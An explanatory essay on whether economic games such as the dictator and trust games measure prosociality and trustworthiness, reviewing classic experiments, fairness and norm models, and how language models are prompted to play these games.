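# Economic games as measures of prosociality and trustworthiness in people and language models

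## The three games and the claim that they measure character

Economic games are experiments with fixed rules in which one person's choices about money affect what another person receives. Economists and psychologists use them to study generosity, trust and cooperation. Much of this research uses three games. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum with a stranger. In the trust game, one person sends money to another, who can choose to send some back. In the public-goods game, the members of a group choose how much to pay into a common fund. A player's score in each game is a number, such as the share of the money given away.

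Researchers often interpret the score as a sign of prosociality, a lasting tendency to benefit others at some cost to oneself. More recently, they have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the games, and have described the results in similar terms. In both cases, inferring a lasting tendency from one small choice takes a long chain of reasoning.

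### The rules

The endowment is the money a player holds at the start of a game. The selfish prediction is what a player would do if they cared only about their own payoff and expected the other players to care only about theirs.

In the dictator game, the first player, the dictator, receives an endowment, such as 10 dollars, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say in the matter. Giving only reduces the dictator's own money, so a selfish dictator is predicted to give nothing. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers, that this is hardly a game, strictly speaking, because only one player makes a decision. The score is the share given, which is usually interpreted as a measure of altruism.

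In the trust game, the first player chooses how much of an endowment to send to the second player. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the second player returns as much or as little as they like. (In many versions the second player has an endowment too.) If the first player sends all of a 10 dollar endowment, the second player receives 30 dollars, and both gain if the second player returns 15. If both players are selfish, the second keeps everything, and the first, foreseeing this, sends nothing. Researchers interpret the share sent as trust and the return ratio, which is the amount returned divided by the multiplied amount received, as trustworthiness. Returning 15 of 30 dollars is a ratio of 0.5. With tripling, the first player breaks even at a ratio of one third.

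In the public-goods game each of N players privately chooses how much of an endowment e to contribute to a group account. The experimenter multiplies the total by a number m, which is larger than one but smaller than N, and divides the result equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not. A player who contributes g therefore ends with

e − g + (m/N) × (the sum of all contributions).

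The fraction m/N is the marginal return, the amount a contributor gets back from each unit they contribute. It is below one, so a player loses money by contributing, whatever the others do, and a selfish player is predicted to contribute nothing. The group gains from every unit contributed, because m is above one. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) used a game with four players, 10 pounds each and a multiplier of two, which makes the marginal return 0.5. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with 20 pounds, and if nobody contributes, each leaves with 10. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player leaves with 25 pounds and the others with 15 each.

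Later studies also often use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version that Thielmann and colleagues give, each player receives 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 7 and the cooperator receives 1. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the prediction for selfish players is that both defect, although both would earn more if they both cooperated.

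In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder accepts, both players receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, neither receives anything. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest one available.

These predictions hold for one-shot games, which people play only once. When the same players meet over several rounds, they can react to each other's earlier choices, so even a wholly selfish player may have a reason to cooperate. Milinski (2026), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Economic Games*, describes the best-known demonstration. In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit computer strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner among 14 entries was "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous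 move. Cooperating early in a long series is therefore weaker evidence of concern for others than cooperating in a one-shot game. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez used one-shot games to exclude reputation-building, learning and the effect of earlier winnings.

### From anomaly to instrument

Of the five games, the prisoner's dilemma was the first to be used in experiments. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND, an American think tank, and Albert Tucker named it in 1950. The dictator and trust games grew out of the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first ran in 1982. Most of their proposers offered more than a token amount and many offered half, but a proposer who offers half may simply fear rejection.

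Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) removed the fear of rejection in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*. They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell University to divide 20 dollars with an anonymous classmate who could not refuse. The students could either keep 18 dollars and give 2, or give each person 10, and 122 chose the even split. Kahneman and colleagues considered this stronger evidence of fairness to strangers than any ultimatum offer, since nobody could retaliate. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) then compared the dictator and ultimatum games, with and without real money, in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. With real money, the two games produced significantly different results, and Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain what ultimatum proposers offer.

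The trust game followed a year later. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed it so that reputation, binding agreements and threats of punishment could not explain the players' choices. Participants played only once, under a double-blind procedure that kept their decisions anonymous. The public-goods game grew out of an older question in economics, whether people will voluntarily pay for things, such as street lighting, that also benefit those who do not pay.

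Gintis (2005) writes that experimenters in this period generally treated unselfish choices as anomalies caused by participants' faulty reasoning. By 2004 this attitude had changed a good deal. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) offered social scientists a set of games for measuring social preferences, the economists' term for a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff because of what others receive or have done. The term covers more than kindness, because the same people who pay to raise another person's payoff in one situation will pay to lower it in another.

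Payment was a large part of the games' appeal. Psychologists had long measured altruism with questionnaires, in which people can exaggerate. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez used a typical one, which asks people how often they have given money to a charity or helped to carry a stranger's belongings. Thielmann and colleagues argue that in a paid game, people must give up money to appear more generous than they are, and that the prospect of losing money also gives them a reason to read the instructions. Forsythe and colleagues found some evidence that payment matters. The results of both their games replicated when they paid the players, but the result of the ultimatum game did not replicate when they paid nothing.

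That is evidence that paying people makes their answers more consistent, at least in one game. It is weaker evidence that paid answers are sincere, because five dollars is not much to spend on looking decent in front of an experimenter. Sometimes only a few players were paid. Kahneman and colleagues told their 161 students that they would draw eight pairs and pay only those, so most of the even splits cost the giver nothing.

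### Four steps from a choice to a character

To claim that a game score measures character, a researcher must record a choice, infer a motive from it, treat the motive as a lasting trait, and expect the trait to show in behavior elsewhere. The trait is the construct, the quality the game is supposed to measure.

Suppose that Ana plays a one-shot dictator game and gives 5 of her 10 dollars to a stranger, for a score of 0.5. The strongest interpretation of this score is that Ana gave because she cares about the stranger, that she cares because she is an altruistic person, and that an altruistic person will also give to charity and help a neighbour. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

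The record of a player's choice can be misleading. Ana may have misunderstood the rules and thought that the stranger could turn her offer down. Such misunderstandings are not rare. In an ultimatum experiment in the same 1986 article, Kahneman and colleagues dropped 22 people who had failed the test questions and kept 115. The available options also affect what people give. A Cornell student who wanted to give 6 of the 20 dollars could not, and had to choose between looking mean and giving 10. According to Thielmann and colleagues, only about a third of dictators give half or more when they can give any amount, compared with three quarters of the Cornell class. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the limited options presumably explain some of the gap.

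If the record is sound and Ana meant to give 5 dollars, her choice shows that she preferred an even split to keeping everything, on that day and under those rules. Thielmann and colleagues count it as an advantage of games that choices express preferences directly, without the assumptions psychologists need to infer, say, prejudice from reaction times. They acknowledge that the reason for a preference is a separate question, and warn that one choice in one game rarely reveals a single motive. In their classification, a pure altruist, who wants the other person to have as much as possible, gives all 10 dollars. Fairness, the wish to make the two outcomes equal, leads to a gift of exactly 5.

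Ana may also be following a rule. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, report that researchers consider the dictator game a pure measure of prosociality, and yet they explain dictators' giving by the psychological cost of breaking a social norm. The model they use can be written for Ana's case. If she gives c dollars and the norm is to give 5, her satisfaction for any gift up to 5 is

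10 − c − γ(5 − c)²,

where γ (gamma) stands for the strength of her wish to follow the norm. Let γ be 2 and let her give only whole dollars. A gift of 5 is then worth 5 to her, a gift of 4 is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and keeping everything is worth 10 − 50 = −40. She gives 5, and the stranger's welfare appears nowhere in the formula.

A person who shares because of a norm is arguably prosocial enough for most purposes as long as the norm doesn't change, since the stranger receives the money either way. Niszczota and Antoniou note that the norm can change when the dictator has worked for the money, because the recipient then seems less deserving. Someone following the norm would then give less, while someone moved only by the stranger's welfare would not have that reason to.

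The other games have the same difficulty. *Reciprocal Motives* observes that a first player in the trust game may send money out of altruism, without expecting any back. Researchers' standard remedy is to compare the same person's choices in two games that differ in one respect. For example, someone who gives nothing as a dictator but offers 4 dollars as an ultimatum proposer was probably worried about rejection.

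Even if Ana really did care about the stranger, she may just have been in a good mood. If she gives 5 dollars on Monday and nothing on Thursday, neither score is good evidence of what sort of person she is. A score meant to measure a lasting trait needs high reliability, which is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same subject. But a reliable score can still be misread as evidence of a motive, because someone who strictly follows the equal-split rule will give 5 dollars every time, even if he doesn't care about the stranger. A trait should also appear in more than one game, and Thielmann and colleagues report that people's choices in different games are far from perfectly consistent.

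The last step concerns external validity, which is how far a result in a game holds for behaviour outside it. Ana might be consistently kind with small sums of somebody else's money and still walk past a neighbour who needs help. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez warn that, without systematic evidence of external validity, the field risks becoming the study of how people play certain games in the laboratory. In their own comparison, people's behaviour in the games poorly predicted their behaviour outside the laboratory.

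This last step can hold even when the second fails. If Ana gives because she follows rules, she may well return lost wallets and pay her share of the bill for the same reason. Her score would then help predict how she acts elsewhere, even though it measures altruism poorly. Evidence that a score predicts behavior is therefore not evidence about the person's motive.

### Language models as players

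A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next in a very large collection of writing. They then train it further so that its continuations are helpful answers. When the program runs, it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

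A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to continue. To have the model play the dictator game, a researcher writes a prompt that explains the rules and asks how many of the 10 dollars to give. If the model's continuation contains "5", the researcher records a score of 0.5, as for Ana.

The program usually picks each fragment partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to "5" on one run and "0" on the next. Researchers therefore use repeated sampling, in which they submit the same prompt many times, each time with no trace of the earlier runs, and collect all the answers. If 80 of 100 runs end in "5" and 20 in "0", the average gift is 4 dollars, an amount the program never produced. Because all 100 answers come from one program, their spread reflects chance in the picking, while the spread in the answers of 100 students also reflects differences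 between people.

Repeated sampling is easy to confuse with repeated play, but each sampling run is a new one-shot game. In repeated play, the researcher adds the record of earlier rounds to each new prompt, so the program's next move can depend on what the other player did.

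## The dictator game: what a gift to a stranger shows

Most people who play the dictator game give something away, and few give more than half. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of 131 studies in a meta-analysis. He found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 percent of the endowment, according to a later meta-analysis, *Taking games* (Flage, 2025). About one dictator in six gave exactly half.

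Few dictators give the average amount. In the 1994 experiments by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 percent gave half, and the rest gave something in between. In other experiments, more people gave nothing or half, and fewer gave an amount in between. An explanation of giving has to account for all three groups.

### A dislike of unequal outcomes

The best-known explanation comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They propose that some people dislike having more or less than the people around them, which they call inequity aversion. In a game with two players, a player's satisfaction is

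own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far the player is ahead of the other).

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The numbers α (alpha) and β (beta) differ between people. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between zero and one, and that α is at least as large as β because people mind being behind more than being ahead. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With a β of 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

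Suppose that a dictator with 10 dollars gives g dollars, and that g is no more than 5. She keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so her satisfaction is

10 − g − β(10 − 2g).

The table shows the result for two people, one with a β of 0.4 and the other with a β of 0.6.

| Gift | Dictator's lead | Satisfaction if β = 0.4 | Satisfaction if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
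| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each extra dollar the dictator gives costs her one dollar and reduces her lead by two, so it changes her satisfaction by 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, every dollar given lowers her satisfaction, so she gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, every dollar raises it until the payoffs are equal, so she gives $5. She never gives more than $5, because she would then lose money and also fall behind.

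The function therefore leaves no room for the dictator who gives 3 dollars, except when β is exactly 0.5 and every gift up to 5 is equally good. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute this prediction. They suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster than the lead itself. A simple way to write this is to square the lead:

10 − g − k(10 − 2g)².

If k is 1/16, the dictator gives 3 dollars, because that is worth 6, while giving nothing is worth 3.75 and giving 5 dollars is worth 5.

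The repaired theory fits better but is harder to distinguish from a rival. Since 10 − 2g is twice 5 − g, the penalty k(10 − 2g)² equals 4k(5 − g)². That is the penalty for breaking a norm of equal division in the formula that Niszczota and Antoniou use, with γ equal to 4k. So one formula describes both a person who dislikes being ahead and a person who dislikes breaking the rule that strangers should share equally. A gift of 3 or 5 dollars fits either description, whether it comes from a student or a language model, so researchers have to change the game to tell the two motives apart.

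### Giving at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving in a series of dictator games with 176 students from economics courses. Giving the other person a point could cost the giver more or less than a point. In one decision, a student divided 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if kept and 1 point to another student if passed on. Another decision reversed these values. Most of the students made eight such decisions, and the last group made eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen decision.

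GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether a set of choices could all come from one stable ranking of outcomes. Suppose a student makes two decisions about how to divide 40 tokens with another student. In decision A, each token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she gives it away. She keeps 5 tokens, so she gets 15 points and the other student gets 35. In decision B, the values are reversed. She keeps 35 tokens, so she gets 35 points and the other student gets 15. But in decision A she could have kept 12 tokens, which would have given her 36 points and the other student 28, more for both than the outcome she chose in B. In decision B she could have kept 15 tokens, which would have given her 15 points, the same as she got in A, and the other student 75 instead of 35. No stable ranking in which more money is better than less can produce both choices.

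Eighteen of the 176 students broke at least one of the consistency rules that Andreoni and Miller checked, and only three did so by more than a small margin. People choosing at random would have done much worse. In Andreoni and Miller's simulations, 78 percent of them failed on the eight decisions and 95 percent on the eleven.

The students' choices were consistent but fit different aims. Forty students kept everything at every price. Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, and eleven maximized the total payoff by giving the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to. Andreoni and Miller classified the rest by which of these patterns their choices most resembled. With everyone classified, about 47 percent of the students were more or less selfish, 30 percent were equalizers and 22 percent maximized the total.

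The eleven students who maximized the total show that a single gift can be a misleading measure of character. When a token was worth the same to both people, they had no reason to prefer one division to another, and six of them kept everything. In an ordinary dictator game, those six would have given nothing, like the forty selfish students, even though they gave everything away whenever a token was worth more to the other person. Fehr and Schmidt's function doesn't fit their choices, since giving everything away left them far behind the other person.

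The last group of students also decided how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents, after the experimenters had fixed the division of the points. If a student had 10 points and the other person had 130, choosing 10 cents gave her 1 dollar and the other person 13. Choosing 6 cents gave her 60 cents and the other person 7.80. Andreoni and Miller report that 23 percent were willing to give up money in this way to make somebody else's payoff smaller. Someone who gives generously in one decision may still act spitefully in another.

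Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism can be described with the ordinary economics of preferences. Their evidence supports this well for a single session under one set of rules. But consistent choices reveal little about motive. A student who ignored the prices and gave away exactly half of her tokens every time would pass the test, because spending a fixed share on each of two goods is consistent in the economist's sense. The pass rate also depends on the prices the experimenter picks. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* finds that moving the prices away from extreme values removes most people's violations.

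Unlike an ordinary dictator, every student in Andreoni and Miller's experiment was both a giver and a recipient, so each could expect some money from another student regardless of her own choices. Andreoni and Miller also expected preferences to change with the rules, the degree of anonymity and the description of the decision, but they left the study of those changes to later work.

### The option to take

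If Ana gives 5 dollars because she cares how much the stranger ends up with, her gift shouldn't depend on features of the game that don't affect the stranger's position. Several experiments have varied such features, and gifts usually changed a great deal.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied what the dictator could do. Students at the University of Maryland sat in two rooms, and both members of each pair received 5 dollars. The dictator received another 5 dollars and could give any part of it to the other student in steps of 50 cents. In a second version, the dictator could also take 1 dollar from the other student, and in a third, up to 5 dollars. Each student took part in only one version. A fourth version kept the option to take up to 5 dollars, but both students first earned their money by working on a charity's mailings for half an hour.

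| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| May take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| May take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| May take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Fehr and Schmidt's theory implies that the share of givers should have stayed at about 71 percent. A dictator in this game is ahead by 5 dollars, so a gift of 2.50 makes the payoffs equal. If she prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing, she should also prefer giving nothing to taking a dollar, because taking increases her lead. This holds for both the original function and the version with a squared penalty. Adding the option to take a dollar should therefore not change her choice, but it halved the share of givers.

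The 71 percent figure is rough because the group with no option to take had only 24 dictators. But Nicholas Bardsley had earlier found the same pattern in a similar experiment, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect of an option to take. However, Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this to how Engel had coded the studies, and found a substantial and significant effect when they replicated his analysis.

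List suggests that people infer from the options what is expected of them. In the ordinary game, an experimenter hands a student some money and asks whether she would like to share it. Keeping it all is the meanest thing she can do. When she can also take money from the stranger, keeping her own is no longer the meanest choice. Alternatively, dictators who are free to take may conclude that the whole sum is theirs. Under either explanation, the option to take changes what the dictator considers proper, even though the stranger still has the same 5 dollars.

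The results undermine the idea that an ordinary gift measures how much the dictator cares about the recipient's payoff, since that concern should not have changed when dictators were given an extra option. List notes that some dictators in every version passed up the most profitable choice, so the results do not show that people are simply selfish.

In a taking game, the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. Unlike a game with an added option to take, it allows exactly the same final divisions as the ordinary game. Flage's meta-analysis comparing taking games with ordinary ones covers 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments. On average, dictators left the recipient 35.5 percent of the money in the taking game and 27.5 percent in the ordinary game. The effect is fairly small, and several studies found no difference while a few found the opposite.

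An option to take makes people less generous, while a taking game makes them more generous. Both results make sense if people judge the act as well as the outcome. Taking somebody else's money seems worse than not giving, so people are more reluctant to do it, and when taking is an option, not giving looks acceptable by comparison. Flage also considers other explanations of the taking game. Dictators who start with the money may feel each gift as a loss, and some people may prefer to leave things as they are. These explanations fit less well with an experiment by Korenok and colleagues that Flage describes, in which most dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with the same possible payoffs and were willing to give up a substantial part of their endowment to avoid taking.

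### Ignorance, anonymity and earned money

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran a dictator game that gave some dictators an excuse to be selfish. In the basic version, dictators could take 6 dollars and give the other person 1, or give both people 5. About three quarters chose 5 dollars each. In another version, dictators saw their own payoffs but not the other person's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the option that paid the dictator 6 dollars was also better for the other person. Dictators could click a button to see the other person's payoffs for free.

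A little under half of the dictators did not click the button to reveal the hidden payoffs. Where those payoffs were the original ones, only a little over a third of the dictators chose 5 dollars each. The groups were small, and some people may have ignored the button out of indifference or haste. But finding out was free, so someone who shares because she cares what the other person receives had an obvious reason to click. Leaving the payoffs hidden makes more sense for someone who shares to avoid feeling mean.

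Other experiments have hidden the dictator's choice from the experimenter, as Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues did in 1994 with a double-blind procedure. Each dictator took an envelope of dollar bills and blank slips of paper to a private place, removed the bills she wanted to keep and replaced them with slips, so that every envelope felt the same. Nobody could connect a gift with a person. Nearly two thirds of these dictators gave nothing, and double-blind procedures of this type have reduced giving by about half.

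Some of the giving in ordinary experiments therefore happens because the experimenter can see it. Even a picture of eyes may have some effect. Nettle et al. (2013) ran a dictator game with 118 people and found that images of watching eyes made them more likely to give something, though the average gift did not increase. This would make sense if people who feel watched want to avoid giving nothing, since a token gift is enough for that. However, a study that Flage describes found no effect of an image of eyes in a taking game.

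Anonymity between the two players also affects giving. In 1999 experiments by Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey, dictators could identify the recipients, and the recipients could say something about themselves. The average gift rose to 52 percent, and about 40 percent of dictators gave more than half. Gifts of more than half could reflect concern for a particular person or a norm of helping someone whose circumstances one knows, but a dislike of unequal outcomes or a rule of equal division doesn't explain them.

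Dictators also give less when they have earned the money. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) had dictators earn 10 or 40 dollars by answering questions from a graduate admissions test. Between 70 and 80 percent of them gave nothing, compared with fewer than 20 percent of dictators who had not earned the money. When dictators who had earned the money were also anonymous to the experimenter, about 95 percent gave nothing.

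In List's fourth version, both students had worked for their money. Only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything, significantly fewer than when the money was a windfall, although taking was just as profitable. Three gave something, and the other 31 left things as they were. Earning the money reduced both giving and taking. This suggests that most of the dictators thought each person should keep what they had earned, rather than that people are simply generous with an experimenter's money and selfish with their own.

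### Norms and concern for others

These experiments have led many researchers to think that dictators follow a norm, a shared idea of what one ought to do in a particular situation. This explanation is hard to test if the only evidence for the norm is what dictators do, because a researcher could then explain any gift by a norm of giving that amount.

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) dealt with this problem by measuring norms separately. They asked people to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, and paid them for matching the rating most others gave. Raters therefore had a financial reason to report what they thought the shared view was, even if another answer would make them look better. Niszczota and Antoniou used the same method with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom, who rated eleven ways of dividing £10 on a four-point scale and could earn 50 pence for a match.

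People usually rate the equal split as the most appropriate action in the ordinary dictator game. Krupka and Weber found that people rate taking as less appropriate than not giving, even when the payoffs are the same. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, these results show that behavior changes with the norm, while people's willingness to comply with norms stays stable.

In the norm formula, a dictator loses γ times the square of the amount by which her gift falls short of the norm. She does best by giving 1/(2γ) dollars less than the norm, or nothing if that would be negative. With a γ of 1/4, she gives 2 dollars less than the norm, so she gives 3 dollars if the norm is 5 and nothing if it is 2. Her score falls from 0.3 to 0 because the norm is lower, even though her character, as far as γ describes it, is the same in both cases.

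A person who cares only about how much each player receives would give the same amount in both cases. The clearest way to separate the two accounts is to change the norm while keeping the payoffs the player cares about the same, and to measure the norm independently. Taking games come close, because only the starting position differs. List's options to take add new outcomes, but they are also good evidence, because the new outcomes should not make someone who cares only about payoffs switch from giving something to giving nothing.

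The experiments with earned money are less decisive. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that players treat an equal split as fair because they enter the laboratory as equals and chance assigns their roles, but they also say that the right standard of comparison is an empirical question. People who have worked for the money may no longer see themselves as equals, and someone with a real preference for fair outcomes could decide that it is fair to keep what they earned. But if this explanation lets the standard of fairness change whenever the description of the game changes, a preference for fair outcomes becomes very hard to distinguish from a norm.

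Anonymity removes the reward for being seen to behave well, but it doesn't separate people who have internalized the norm from people who care about the recipient, since both will still share in private. The free button in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment separates these two motives better, at least among people who refuse to click it. Those who click and then share could have either motive.

A defender of the dictator game can accept most of this and reply that following a norm at a cost is prosocial. Much ordinary decency probably works this way. List himself compares the laboratory to meeting an old lady crossing the street, where the situation suggests that we are responsible for her and we act as the norm requires.

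This is a good reply to the charge that norm-based giving is fake, but it changes what the score measures. On this view, the score reflects both a player's willingness to do what seems appropriate and their idea of what is appropriate in that game. The same willingness may lead a player to split the money evenly in one version and take a good deal in another, where dictators took an average of $2.48 from a stranger. That may be one reason the games in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's study poorly predicted helping and donating elsewhere.

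A researcher would need to see what Ana does when she has an excuse to keep the money before attributing her gift to concern for the stranger. Ana would provide better evidence of concern if she checked what the stranger stood to lose when she could have remained ignorant, or if she still gave 5 dollars when the rules allowed her to take money from the stranger.

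## The trust game: separating trust and trustworthiness from other motives

In the trust game, unlike the dictator game, the first player (the sender) may get some money back, and so may send it in the hope of a profit. The second player (the receiver) then divides a sum much as a dictator does, but the money is there because the sender chose to send it. To interpret the amount sent as trust, or the return ratio as trustworthiness, a researcher has to separate the motives these differences introduce from the generosity and rule-following that already complicate the dictator game.

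### The first experiment

Berg and colleagues ran the game with 32 pairs of undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. Senders sat in one room and receivers in another, and each player got ten one-dollar bills. Receivers kept their ten dollars, and the experimenters tripled any money the senders passed to them.

Thirty of the 32 senders sent some money. Five sent all $10, six sent exactly half, and the average was $5.16. Receivers were far more divided. Of the 28 whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. The average return was $4.66, so senders lost an average of 50 cents.

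Berg and colleagues tested whether senders had simply failed to foresee how many receivers would keep the money. They gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. The new senders sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, and got back $6.46, so ignorance of how receivers behave does not explain the sending. But the summary also gave purely selfish senders some reason to send money, since senders who had risked $5 in the first experiment had received an average of $7.17 back.

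### When sending pays

Suppose a sender passes on s of her 10 dollars and the return ratio is r. She ends with

10 − s + 3rs = 10 + s(3r − 1).

Each dollar sent therefore earns 3r − 1, so the sender breaks even when r is one third. If she cares only about her own money and doesn't mind risk, she should send everything when she expects a ratio of 0.40 and nothing when she expects 0.30. Two equally selfish people can thus get the highest and lowest possible trust scores because their expectations of a stranger differ by 0.10.

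The guess is hard because actual returns are close to the break-even point. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants in total. Senders typically send about half of their endowment. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports a mean return ratio of 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114, and uses the human figures as a benchmark for language models' predictions about returns. At the mean ratio, each dollar sent brings back about $1.12 (3 × 0.372), so someone who sends all $10 can expect to finish with $11.16. Sending is therefore a reasonable bet even without any goodwill.

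Sending money is risky. If the share returned is one standard deviation below the mean, the sender gets back 77 cents per dollar sent, and if it is one above, $1.46. This standard deviation presumably describes how the averages of different experiments vary, and individual receivers vary much more. Johnson and Mislin found that the multiplier significantly affects the share returned, so an average over many experiments is only a rough guide to any one version. If the experimenter doubles the money instead of tripling it, the sender needs half of it back to break even, and at the mean share of 0.372 gets back only 74 cents per dollar.

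Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a lower estimate from Colin Camerer's 2003 survey of the field, which puts the return to trust at around zero. They remark that people who saw sending money purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. The difference between zero and 12 percent is small compared with the variation between experiments, so I would not put much weight on either figure.

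### What goes into the amount sent

Senders who agree about the odds can still choose differently. If three in four receivers return half of the tripled money and the rest return nothing, a sender who sends $10 ends up with $15 three times out of four and nothing otherwise, an average of $11.25. A cautious person could believe these odds and still keep her $10.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who like risk therefore send more. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a study by Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson in which sending was related to how people described their own taste for risk, but not to their choices between gambles for money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser suspect that such gambles are too unlike the trust game, since they usually have different payoffs and involve no second person.

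Generosity is easier to isolate. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, had 32 pairs at the University of Arizona play the trust game under rules like those of Berg and colleagues. In another 30 pairs, the sender had the same choices and the experimenter still tripled the money, but the receiver could not return any, so senders could not be hoping to get some back. This control is a dictator game in which giving the other person a dollar costs the sender only 33 cents.

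In the control, 19 of the 30 senders still sent something. The average across all 30 was $3.63, compared with $5.97 in the trust game, so senders gave about three fifths as much even when there was nobody to trust. Cox attributes the remaining $2.34 to trust in a stricter sense, meaning sending that rests on a belief that the receiver will not keep too much. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010 on each of three tests). It is clearest at the top of the range, where 13 of 32 senders sent everything in the trust game, compared with 4 of 30 in the control.

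The dislike of unequal outcomes in Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot explain the gifts in the control. Both players start with 10 dollars, so a sender who passes on one dollar ends up with 4 dollars less than the receiver. These senders look more like the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment who gave tokens to whichever player would earn the most from them, though the senders may also have been following a norm.

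Cox's subtraction works for groups but not for individuals. If Ana sends $6 in the trust game, a researcher can't subtract the control group's average of $3.63 and attribute the rest to trust, because she might have sent nothing in the control, or the same $6. To measure her trust, the researcher would need her to play both games.

The subtraction also assumes that removing the receiver's choice changes nothing else. One of the article's referees objected that the two games might bring different norms of fairness to mind, and Cox left the question to later work. List's experiments, in which an option to take money changed what dictators gave, make this a serious objection. Another referee worried about a bias in the opposite direction, because a sender in the trust game may hold back if she would feel angry and betrayed when the receiver kept everything, which cannot happen in the control.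 Cox replied that the comparison would then understate trust.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested for this fear of betrayal directly. They gave a first player the choice between a guaranteed 10 dollars and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. In one version of the gamble, a random draw decided the outcome. In another, a second person decided, and received 15 dollars if the first player got 15 but 22 if the first player got 8. A third version kept the second person's payoffs but left the decision to a random draw.

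Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players for the lowest probability of getting the 15 dollars at which they would gamble, rather than for a yes or no. They compared each answer with a probability that the player did not know. If this probability was at least as high as the answer, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise the player got the 10 dollars. Players do best to answer honestly under this rule, because a player who exaggerates may miss a gamble she wanted. With a human partner, the hidden probability was the share of second players who had chosen the fair outcome, which was 9 out of 31, or 29 percent. Bohnet and Zeckhauser used the same 29 percent for the random draws.

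Someone who cares only about the average amount of money would ask for a probability of (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29.

| Who decides the outcome | First players | Average probability required | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no second person | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Random draw, second person affected | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Second person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Adding a passive second person made little difference, so concern about that person's payoff does not explain the jump to 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to a cost of betrayal, over and above the lost money. A rough calculation gives an idea of its size. If a 54 percent chance of 15 dollars is just good enough to match a certain 10, the bad outcome must feel like x dollars, where

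0.54 × 15 + 0.46x = 10.

This makes x about $4.13. The same calculation for the draw that affects a second person gives $7.65. By this measure, getting $8 feels about $3.50 worse when a person is to blame than when chance is. The calculation treats an average answer as if it came from one person who is indifferent to risk, so the figure is only an illustration. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also acknowledge that people may enjoy having their trust rewarded, in which case the experiment measures how much people dislike betrayal minus that enjoyment.

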